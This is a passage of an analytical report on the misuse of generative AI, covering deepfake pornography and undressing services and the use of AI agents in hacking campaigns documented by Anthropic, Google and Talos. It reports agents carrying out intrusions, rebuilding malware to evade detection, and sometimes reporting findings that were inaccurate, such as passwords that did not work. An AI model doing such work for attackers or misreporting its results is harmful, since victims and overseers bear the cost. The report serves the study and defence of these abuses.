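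New kinds of misuse since 2019 explain some of the difference, but differences in what each source counts as one case probably explain more. Deeptrace counted every video on a pornography site, while the AI Incident Database counts a lawsuit against 16 deepfake pornography websites as one incident. The database also counts at least 129 fakes from South Korea's 2024 election campaign as one incident, and a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly cheated more than 20,000 people as another. A single false advertisement in which a Slovenian surgeon recommends a cure for parasites counts as one incident too.

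Vocabulary also affects which misuse people look for. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, and found that the word "deepfakes" strongly shaped what misuse interviewees expected and which countermeasures took priority. The Google researchers also had the word on their list of search terms. People who expect deepfakes will search for them and may overlook propaganda in ordinary text.

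| Source | Unit counted | Actor most often found | Actor likely to be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | tactic in a media report | no count; the commonest goal was swaying opinion | skilled intruders, members of closed forums |
| IPIE | reported use in an election | unknown, then candidates and parties | anyone outside politics |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | fake image or video | no count; campaigns and officials feature prominently | voice cloners, makers of fakes in other languages |
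| AI Incident Database | event of any size | scammers, judging by theme | anyone the press ignores |
| Scans of deepfake and model-sharing sites | video or model file | makers of pornography and of models of real women | swindlers and propagandists |
| Developers' ban records | account or network | propagandists, scammers and hackers | users of other firms' or open-weight models |

Scans of websites include those by Deeptrace and by Hawkins and colleagues. Ban records overrepresent hacking and propaganda, partly because the companies' investigators look for them. Newsio's *OpenAI says bad actors are using its platform to disrupt elections* (2024) reports that OpenAI, in an update devoted to "influence and cyber operations", said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks. Most of the attention to Anthropic's published bans has likewise gone to hacking cases. A teenager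 who asks a hosted model for a fake nude and is refused would not appear in such an update, even if thousands of others did the same.

### No release dates

None of these sources systematically records how long a model had been available before someone first misused it. Calculating this requires knowing which model and version the person used, and a reporter who sees a fake video rarely knows either.

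The AI Incident Database has placeholder pages titled *Unknown disinformation actors* and *Unknown generative AI tools*. At least three of the 148 incidents in the summer batch have no date, and another is dated 1 January 2020, which may only stand for the year. The Purdue researchers' overview of their database lists a fake's source, sharer and target, but not the model used to make it. Marchal and colleagues noted the tool where they could, but published no counts by tool. Developers know which of their models a banned user chose, but the dates they publish may be those of the bans rather than the misuse.

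The incident collections also provide little evidence of whether a developer had foreseen the misuse. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* has a category for plausible uses that a developer failed to anticipate, and only 6 of its 499 incidents are in it. Most news articles don't describe developers' threat models, which are often private, so six is better read as the number of failures visible from outside than as evidence that developers rarely fail to anticipate misuse.

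## 2024–2026: undressing services, open video models and mass users

Incident databases rarely record when a model came out, but both the release and the first reactions are dated for the Chinese video model Wan 2.1. Alibaba published the model's code and weights on 25 February 2025. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reported that hobbyists who make AI pornography began using it within about 24 hours and had already shared dozens of short videos. At least two pornographic variants had also appeared on Civitai, a few hours apart, and users had downloaded each of them hundreds of times. Nobody has published exactly how long after the release the first variant appeared, so its timing is known only to within about a day.

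The videos may have shown only invented adults, so they were not necessarily misuse. But on the Wednesday, a member of a Telegram channel for non-consensual AI pornography was already praising Wan 2.1. The member wrote that it handled complicated movement better than HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Tencent had released in December. 404 Media described excitement in such groups but no fake of a particular woman, so there is no date for the first documented misuse in the strict sense. Such misuse very likely followed soon, because Civitai's rules did not stop users from making these fakes on their own computers.

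The hobbyists were fast, as they had been with the image model Flux six months earlier, because they already had a website, a shared library and experience with such tools. In 2017 and 2018, more than two months passed between the first face-swap clips and a program that beginners could use.

### One photograph

Video models also made it easier to target people who aren't famous. Stable Diffusion users generally had to train a LoRA file on a set of photographs of a particular woman to put her into a picture, but Wan and HunyuanVideo can animate a single photograph.

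The difference appears in the fake sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues collected from a 4chan request board in early 2026. About 60 percent of the videos showed non-celebrities, compared with 53 percent of the images. SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity add-ons, accounted for 36 percent of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18 percent of those of non-celebrities. Among video models, Wan accounted for two-thirds of the videos and HunyuanVideo for 7 percent. Wan's share varied less than SDXL's, at 61 percent of the celebrity videos and 71 percent of the rest.

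404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that most of the non-consensual videos it investigated came from mainstream hosted generators, such as Pixverse. Most of these generators came from Chinese companies, and their owners had millions of dollars in venture capital. The tools lacked basic filters, and users had to supply only a photograph and a short description. Open models, which were free but took more skill, played a smaller role.

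These findings don't necessarily conflict. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector that estimates which model made a video, but not where the model ran. It therefore can't distinguish a customer of a website that rents out Wan from a hobbyist running Wan on an expensive graphics card.

Wan's lead may also reflect its general popularity. Kamachee and colleagues compared each open video model's share of explicit material with its share of other material. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the model has a larger share of explicit material than of other material.

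| Model | Mentions on Reddit | Variants on Civitai and an archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | not available |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

They single out all four models, but only Wan is above 1 on every measure. Even Wan accounted for 91 percent of the ordinary videos on Civitai, only slightly less than its 94 percent share of the explicit ones. The comparison also uses explicit material in general as a stand-in for non-consensual material, which is much harder to count.

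The developers of these models published little about possible misusers. Kamachee and colleagues checked the English-language documents for ten open video models. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence about filtering explicit material out of the training data, and the company did not answer the researchers' questions. Five of the ten licences, including Tencent's, forbid non-consensual intimate images, so those developers had foreseen the problem. None of the developers reported testing what their model could do after fine-tuning. Civitai users fine-tuned Wan within about a day of its release.

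More thorough filtering of training data might have slowed misuse. Civitai had 37,075 explicit variants of the first Stable Diffusion and 19,015 of SDXL, but only 186 of version 2, whose training data Stability AI had filtered. Version 2 was unpopular for other reasons too, so filtering probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### From the model to the customer

Most people who want a fake nude use an undressing service instead of downloading a model. A developer publishes a model, hobbyists fine-tune it and share the variants, and the service's operator builds a simple website, app or chat bot that runs one of them. The customer uploads a photograph and often pays.

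*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind this trade using more than a hundred sources. It identifies 11 kinds, including the models themselves, search engines, app stores and payment processors. Many of the companies involved earn money from the trade, though few set out to sell fake nudes.

| Who | What they earn |
|---|---|
| Developer of an open model | nothing from a download |
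| Maker of an add-on | usually nothing, sometimes a few dollars for a paid request |
| Undressing service | as little as $0.06 an image, but more than $36 million across the trade |
| User who recruits customers | free credits |
| App store | a share of the app's revenue |
| Hosting and payment companies | their usual fees |

The $36 million is an estimate by the publication Indicator, which examined 85 undressing sites. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph. It estimated that the apps had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Many customers probably wanted an ordinary photo editor or face-swap app, so these totals are a poor measure of demand for fake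 nudes. Google and Apple removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

The step from open models to undressing services has the least evidence. Operators advertise that they use AI without naming the model, and Ding and colleagues knew of no study tracing the connection. The services also don't need a recent model. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes about 200 undressing programs built on older open-source tools such as DeepNude and the face-swap program DeepFaceLab. Operators have probably switched to newer open models, which are better and still free, but this is a guess based on their incentives.

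### Six dollars a request

Civitai users could also pay one another directly through bounties, which were requests that offered a reward in the site's currency for the best response. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* analysed 4,847 public bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. A language model sorted them by theme, and a researcher checked those it had labelled as deepfakes.

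That left 323 requests for depictions of real people, about 7 percent of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. The remaining two had several targets or none that the researchers could specify. Actors and actresses were the largest group of targets. In four cases the requester claimed the pictures were of themselves or their spouse, which nobody could verify.

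Only 24 of the 323 requests counted as explicit under Civitai's ratings, but this is weak evidence of what the buyers wanted. Most requests on the site were for LoRA files, which a buyer could use to make explicit pictures at home. The study may also have missed explicit deepfake requests, because the language model would not process explicit pictures and judged those requests only by their titles and descriptions.

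Explicit requests of all kinds paid $6.00 on average, and other requests paid $5.30. Together they paid about $27,000 in fifteen months, not counting private payments. Most of this was hobbyists paying other hobbyists small sums. A fifth of the users who requested deepfakes posted 56 percent of those requests. Some users kept requesting them after Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024.

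### Teachers and recruiters

*It Takes a Forum* examined what keeps these communities going, using 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. The researchers labelled a sample of the 4chan comments by hand and trained software to recognise roles such as teacher, maker and requester in the rest.

Teachers, who answered technical questions and shared guides, wrote only 1.3 percent of the 4chan comments. But of 71 named users who began posting fakes during the study, 40 had previously interacted with a teacher. The researchers conclude that disrupting the teachers could be more effective than removing pictures. This is plausible, but the figure of 40 needs to be compared with the figure for users who never made a fake. If half of them had also talked to a teacher, the lessons may have made little difference.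 Named users also wrote only about 4 percent of the comments, and the anonymous users who wrote the rest may learn in other ways.

People who asked for a fake picture, rather than for instructions on making one, seldom got it. The software detected replies containing a fake to 62 of 17,702 requests. It probably missed many, because it analysed only text and was poor at identifying a comment's purpose, but even a tenfold undercount would leave more than 95 percent of requests unfulfilled. People whose requests fail can learn to make the picture themselves or use a commercial service.

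Undressing services used referral rewards to get their customers to promote them on Reddit. The researchers found 1,543 users who mentioned an undressing app, 1,021 of whom posted a referral link. Some apps gave users free credits for each new paying customer they referred. One post about an undressing bot attracted more than 380 replies with referral links, some perhaps from automated accounts. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app gave itself the right to cancel credits, and people largely stopped promoting it.

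The 4chan thread was mainly for enthusiasts, and the software counted 6,098 comments requesting a celebrity and 190 requesting a private individual. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied a few months later, where people ask others to make fakes for them, requests for non-celebrities were almost three times as common as requests for celebrities. Some of the contrast is an artefact, because software that processes only text will miss a photograph of a classmate posted without a name. Still, the contrast fits a division between people who enjoy making fakes and people who have a particular victim in mind.

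### After MrDeepFakes

The deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users when it closed around 5 May 2025. Its operators said a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Nobody has confirmed that the bill caused the closure.

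Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, asked whether activity on three other sites then fell or rose. They used a synthetic control, an imaginary forum section assembled from real ones:

Ŷ_t = w₁X₁t + w₂X₂t + … + w_nX_nt

Here X₁t to X_nt are the numbers of new posts in week t in n ordinary pornography sections of the same site. The weights w are not negative and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that Ŷ matched the number of new posts in the section for fakes as closely as possible before 28 April, the day of the House vote. Any gap between the two after that date is the estimated combined effect of the vote and the closure.

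They then repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the events had affected it instead. The last column shows where the section for fakes ranks by how much worse the match became after 28 April.

| Section | Average gap (posts a week) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
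| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Website A and the "AI-generated" section of Website B also gained more new contributors than expected. (The researchers withheld both sites' names to avoid advertising them.) The 4chan result is the least certain, because a section would rank first out of ten by chance one time in ten. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote.

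Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the increases as users moving between sites. But the rise on Website A began in March, before either event. They suggest this may reflect anticipation of the American bill or new enforcement of a British law. Better software could also explain the increases. Wan 2.1 had come out two months before the vote, and improved AI tools would increase posts in a section for AI fakes without much affecting posts of ordinary pornography. The gap could have opened even if Congress had not acted and MrDeepFakes had stayed up. The study is good evidence that the trade did not collapse on these sites, but it can't show where the users of MrDeepFakes went.

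Civitai banned models of real people in the same month, under pressure from payment processors, and there is more direct evidence that users adapted to this ban. Kamachee and colleagues report that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months. Cui and colleagues found that people on the 4chan board shared almost all their explicit add-ons through a single archive site. Another site had deleted 63 percent of the archived files at least once, but they were still available in the archive.

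### Classmates and colleagues

The clearest evidence of misuse by people with no special interest in AI comes from schools. According to a count cited in *It Takes a Forum*, pupils at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have used undressing tools on classmates since 2023. The count includes at least 600 victims, with more than 60 alleged in one North American case. The count must be far too low, because *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports victims from more than 500 schools in South Korea alone.

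The South Korean cases came to light in May 2024, when journalists exposed networks of Telegram chat rooms whose members made and shared sexual fakes of women and girls. People from the same school or institution would join a room, pool photographs of someone they all knew, and turn the photographs into abusive images. The victims included pupils and teachers. In September, 6,000 women gathered near Hyehwa Station in Seoul to demand punishment for those who made, distributed or viewed the images. They accused the courts of leniency and the police of not trying hard enough to investigate.

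These Korean rooms were online communities whose members had a victim in common, unlike r/deepfakes, where strangers shared an interest in a technique. Cha and colleagues also trace the rooms to abuse that predates generative AI, including spy-camera filming and the "Nth rooms", Telegram groups exposed in 2019 in which men extorted sexual material from women. People were already sharing such images in closed groups when the new tools arrived. Accounts of the scandal don't establish which model the members used, so we can't tell how soon after its release they began using it.

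Adults also target people they know. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan request board and classified 86 percent as requests for AI-made sexual images of real people. Most targets were private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok posted the results as public replies. X restricted the chatbot's image tool to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, but journalists found that non-subscribers could still use it through Grok's website and app, and elsewhere on X. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store.

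Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made don't agree. Ding and colleagues cite a figure of more than 6,700 an hour, and Kamachee and colleagues give a peak of 7,751 an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 that showed children. That averages about 11,400 an hour, well above the peak Kamachee and colleagues give. The estimates presumably count different things, such as public replies alone or everything Grok produced. Even at half the lowest hourly rate, Grok would have made almost 900,000 sexualised images in 11 days.

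Enthusiasts in the 4chan thread seem to have begun misusing Grok at least two months before X's ordinary users did. From June to November 2025, Grok accounted for about 13 percent of the thread's mentions of models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. One member wrote in October that people were posting celebrity deepfakes made with Grok and Meta's AI every day. xAI had chosen to let its video generator produce explicit material, which few other leading companies did. The thread is, however, better evidence of what its members discussed than of what they made.

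That lead could be much shorter for the next tool of this kind. Someone who uses an undressing app has to want a fake nude enough to find a service and upload a picture. On X, the photograph was already there, and a user who saw another person's request could copy the request in seconds. Grok also published the image immediately, often where the woman could see it. The first attempt, the first public artefact and the first identified victim could all come from a single reply.

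If a new feature reached 100 million people on its first day and one in 100,000 of them tried it on a photograph of somebody they know, there would be 1,000 misusers by the evening, and none would have needed a forum, a teacher or an add-on. A few enthusiasts might still misuse it first, because they try everything, but they would be ahead by hours at most. By this report's definitions, most of the 1,000 would be lone hobbyists, although "hobbyist" suggests more commitment than posting a single reply requires.

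Because Grok's replies were public, outsiders could also count them within days, whereas the Telegram undressing bot of 2019 ran for more than 15 months before researchers described it. Nobody has a comparable count of the images that customers of undressing apps make in private, so Grok's share of the total may be smaller than the coverage suggests. Because Grok is a hosted model, xAI could have blocked the requests at any time.

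### Whom the EU ban targets

The EU has banned AI systems for making such images since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibit selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. They also cover child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

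The ban is aimed mainly at commercial operators. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate safeguards against producing this material, such as abuse detection. This covers undressing apps, whose whole purpose is illegal, and general chatbots with poor filters, such as Grok in January. The ban also mentions "using" these systems, but the AI Act exempts individuals from its duties for users when their activity is purely personal, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate is still a matter for the school and the criminal law.

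American state laws on intimate deepfakes mostly target individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 such laws and found only five that explicitly address technology companies. Minnesota passed another in May 2026, which forbids owners of websites and apps from letting people use them to undress others in images. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours, but it doesn't regulate the tools that produce the images.

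It is less clear what the EU ban means for the developer of an open-weight model. Published weights are not a finished service, and the people who build services from them may live outside the EU or hide their names.

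## 2025–2026: who has used AI agents for hacking

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some hackers were using AI to make up for a lack of technical skill. Someone in Britain who apparently couldn't write encryption code was selling ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Another criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In November Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By autumn 2026 the published cases also included university students and a lone political activist.

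### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A hacker who asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT for a program must copy it, run it and report any errors back to the chatbot. An agent is a language model connected to software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The model uses each result to produce the next command, until the task is finished or a person intervenes.

The software around the model, which programmers call "scaffolding", can keep notes between sessions, run many copies of the model at once, and give each copy a small part of a larger job. This mainly saves a hacker labour, since one person can set agents to work on several targets and check on them occasionally. Splitting up the job can also hide its purpose, because each part may look like ordinary computer maintenance.

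New scaffolding can give an existing model new uses, which makes it harder to say what is "new". For example, Claude Code, an agent that works with various Claude models, came out as a preview in February 2025 and became generally available in May.

### The order in which cases became public

The dates of use below are again the latest by which each use had begun.

| In use by | Disclosed | Who | What the model did |
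|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | August 2025 | suspected Chinese state group | gave advice and wrote code |
| January 2025 | August 2025 | ransomware seller in Britain | wrote the difficult parts of the product |
| June 2025 | August 2025 | extortionist | carried out intrusions |
| June 2025 | by November 2025 | Russian state group APT28 | supplied commands to malware |
| September 2025 | November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002 | did most of the intrusion work |
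| spring 2026 | September 2026 | French-speaking activist | ran teams of agents |
| August 2026 | September 2026 | Russian spies, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, Chinese students | from assistance to unattended work |
| November 2026 | November 2026 | Russian-speaking hackers | the whole attack, according to Google |

The first three cases come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The extortionist's targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The extortionist threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking files, and used Claude to work out from each victim's finances how much to demand, from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The ransomware seller charged $400 to $1,200 and had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic did not report any victims of the seller's products.

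The suspected Chinese group used Claude for nine months against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam. The campaign was disclosed in August 2025, so it must have begun by about November 2024.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that APT28 used against Ukraine in June 2025. The malware sent prewritten prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The malware wasn't quite an agent, because the model did not receive the results and choose a next step.

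Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. At the least favourable ratio, ten minutes of review for each hour of work, one person could supervise six such jobs at once.

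Anthropic based its estimate that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on the volume and timing of requests, but didn't explain what counts as a unit of work. If it counted individual actions, the agent's share would almost inevitably be high, because a program can take several actions a second. People still chose the targets, approved the break-ins and decided which data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

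In September 2026 Anthropic described a much wider range of actors. The most capable was probably a Russian espionage operation that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Its targets included Ukrainian officials and makers of drone components.

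Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it, used agents to find and exploit stolen passwords and access keys. One affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers of a software company in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with a political cause, targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist also built a search engine for looking up the personal details of people connected to a political movement.

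Anthropic's account also makes it easier to classify the Chinese undergraduates, whom CyberScoop described only briefly. Two of the group's members were studying computing in Hunan province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group studied foreign government networks and ran 13 agents that collected military and policy documents on a schedule, which looks like work for a state. But Anthropic also reports that the group's hands-on break-ins concentrated on victims in China, and it names no government client. The evidence fits trainees who hoped to sell to the state or its contractors at least as well as it fits a state unit.

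Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, covers the latest case and reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent, which was fast but left obvious traces. Their language doesn't show whether they were criminals or worked for a state.

### Criminals or a state?

If advice from a chatbot counts, states appear slightly earlier than criminals in Anthropic's record. On 22 October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts, apparently to support a malware campaign. Anthropic banned two before the group had typed anything, and the group abandoned the others, so this barely counts as an attempt. The campaign against Vietnam had begun by about late November. The ransomware seller's earliest known advertisement, the first public trace of that operation, is from 17 January 2025. All three began before Claude Code existed.

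The first hacker on record to use an AI agent was a criminal. Anthropic identified the extortion campaign in June 2025 and GTG-1002 in mid-September. The extortionist was using Claude Code within about four months of its preview and at most weeks after its general release. If APT28's malware counts as an agent, though, the first recorded uses by a state and a criminal were within a month of each other.

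A three-month lead is small when the dates show when the attacks were detected, not when they began. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests, at rates no human could match. A state group that worked more slowly could have started in spring 2025 without anyone noticing.

Scale doesn't settle the order either. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets and the extortionist had at least 17, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins by GTG-1002. The extortionist may have had more victims, although Anthropic wrote that the campaign "potentially" affected the 17 organisations.

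The answer also depends on how much a human did, and Anthropic's accounts of the extortion case differ. In August 2025 Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop" in that case, and presented GTG-1002 as the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. Both descriptions could be accurate if the extortionist directed every stage and Claude did the work in each, but a reader who had only Klein's description would credit the extortionist with the first such attack.

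Google set a stricter standard: a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. Its analysts had still not seen one in September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported, but they announced one two months later. Three actors have thus been first at something close to an autonomous attack: a criminal, a state group and hackers of unknown allegiance. Security companies get more attention for reporting a first than a second, so the useful detail in each announcement is what humans still had to do.

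### Eight hundred and thirty-two banned accounts

Anthropic chose its case studies because they were notable, so they can't show what most misusers do. A larger study by its staff, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), comes closer. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

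Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They add these components instead of multiplying them as conventional formulas do, so a zero in one doesn't make the whole score zero. A beginner with no criminal intent who accidentally produces a dangerous program can therefore get a substantial score, and so can a malware author with no known victim. The score is meant to show which cases deserve attention, and it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

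The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. If the accounts were split about evenly between the halves, the rise is far too large to be chance. It could still have happened because Anthropic got better at finding and documenting riskier accounts. For that alone to explain the whole rise, a riskier account's chance of entering the study, relative to a low-risk account's, would have to have grown to about two and a half times what it was.

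That change is large but plausible. In August 2025, near the end of the first half, Anthropic began building a detector for campaigns like the extortion case, and it expanded its detection of hacking again after GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but also note that accounts in the second half used Claude less for building tools and more for work inside a victim's network. This is evidence that behaviour changed, although a detector designed to find intrusions would produce the same pattern. Better detection and a real change in behaviour probably both contributed.

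The study includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed, banned, and had enough detail about to match their activity to the catalogue. The need for detail skews the sample towards people who used Claude a lot and openly. A teenager who asks two questions about breaking into the school's network and then gives up leaves little to match. The study also counts each account as a separate actor, although one actor can have several accounts, as the North Korean group did.

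The same filter affects the finding that 80 percent of the actors had used Claude Code. The share among all hackers who misuse Claude is probably lower, because an agent that runs hundreds of commands leaves a far richer record than a short conversation. The study can't be used to rank criminals, hobbyists and states, because it anonymises the accounts and doesn't count how many belonged to each group.

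The most important result for threat models is that technical skill was only weakly linked to risk. Guru and colleagues removed the skill rating from the risk score and found a correlation of 0.28 between that rating and the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest. The number of techniques was also a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had more.

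Selection can also weaken a correlation. Suppose that 1,000 misusers include 500 skilled people, 400 of whom score high on the rest of the scale, and 500 unskilled people, 100 of whom score high. The correlation between skill and a high score is 0.6. Now suppose that everyone who is skilled or scores high leaves enough detail to enter a study, but only a quarter of the others do. The study then includes all 500 skilled people but only 200 unskilled people, 100 of whom score high. The correlation falls to 0.3, almost the published figure. A weak correlation among well-documented accounts is therefore compatible with a fairly strong one among misusers in general.

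Analysts have to infer what a person can do from a record in which the model wrote much of the code, and errors in judging skill would weaken the correlation further.

### Has the skill gap closed?

Anthropic wrote of these cases in its September 2026 report that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals, and that small criminal groups and states now differed mainly in intent rather than sophistication. If this is right, a developer can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack comes from a state, and OpenAI's tiers for GPT-2 are out of date.

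There is good evidence that AI agents let one person run hacking campaigns that used to require several. The activist, working alone, got into 14 organisations, and one ShinyHunters affiliate used a break-in at a software provider to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. But this doesn't mean that such campaigns now require less skill. Klein's description of the 2025 extortion case was narrower than Anthropic's later claim. He said that a *sophisticated* individual could now do what had taken a team of sophisticated people.

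Cases in which AI replaced skill are harder to find. Anthropic says AI turned the activist from a low-level hacker into an advanced threat, but offers little evidence of what the activist could do beforehand. The Chinese undergraduates had formal training, and one was good enough to be interviewed for a professional hacking job. The ransomware seller is a better example, because the seller seemed unable to fix technical problems without Claude, but ransomware that sells doesn't necessarily work well in an attack.

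The best example of AI replacing skill involves fraud rather than hacking. North Korea places workers in remote programming jobs abroad under false identities to earn money for the regime. Anthropic found that some of them couldn't write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs. The regime used to train such workers for years. But their work was ordinary programming, which Claude is built for and which no defender was trying to stop.

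Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, drew on different evidence and concluded instead that a hacker's existing skill largely determines what he can achieve with AI. Its researchers collected chat logs and instruction files that hackers had left on computers, which let them see hackers using several companies' models as well as models without safeguards.

One novice in their collection wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model built a working one, but he didn't understand it, and when he asked for repairs the model's replies began to include objections. In another case, a junior security tester's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding one that worked. At the other extreme, the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen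 specialised agents, which ran unattended. They broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Talos also describes people who had one skill but lacked another. The operator of a bulk email scheme understood how mail providers limit and block senders, but he couldn't program and barely looked at the code. AI gave him a platform that worked, though it had faults. His effectiveness still came from his knowledge of the email business.

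The Talos collection includes only people careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could find them, so it probably omits disciplined state groups. Their absence would make the most skilled users look less capable than they are, so the true difference between novices and experts may be larger than Talos found.

Google's findings support Talos's account more than Anthropic's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first known case of hackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way of attacking a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The criminal hackers planned to use it on a large scale. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which included an invented severity rating and textbook-style explanations. It did not think they had used its own model, Gemini.

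Google said these criminals had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", according to The Next Web. Even so, errors in their code probably interfered with the exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

State backing didn't guarantee success with agents either. CyberInsider reports that a China-linked espionage group tried and failed to build an agent that would study a target and choose its own actions. ITPro describes another case from the same September 2026 findings, in which a financially motivated hacker took over an organisation's cloud computers, installed a team of agents there and ran a mass attack in six hours. On this evidence, at least one criminal was ahead of at least one state group. This supports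 Anthropic's view that the class of actor is a poor guide to sophistication, but it doesn't show that skill has stopped mattering.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI adds a fixed amount to everyone's ability or multiplies the ability they already have. If a novice can do 1 unit of damage and an expert 10, and AI adds 10 units to each, they end up at 11 and 20, and the expert's advantage shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold. If AI instead multiplies both by five, they end up at 5 and 50. The expert can still do ten times as much damage, and the absolute gap grows from 9 units to 45. Anthropic's claim resembles the additive case, while Talos calls AI a "force multiplier" in the hands of skilled hackers.

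Both are probably right about different tasks. Writing a convincing email or a routine program is close to the addition, because the model can do the whole job. Choosing a valuable target, noticing that an agent has invented a result, and staying hidden for months still depend on the person. So the gap between states and individuals has narrowed a great deal in labour but less in skill. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's group, told reporters that all hackers can now be assumed to use AI in some capacity, which would mean that experts are gaining from it too.

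### Why the strongest models hardly appear

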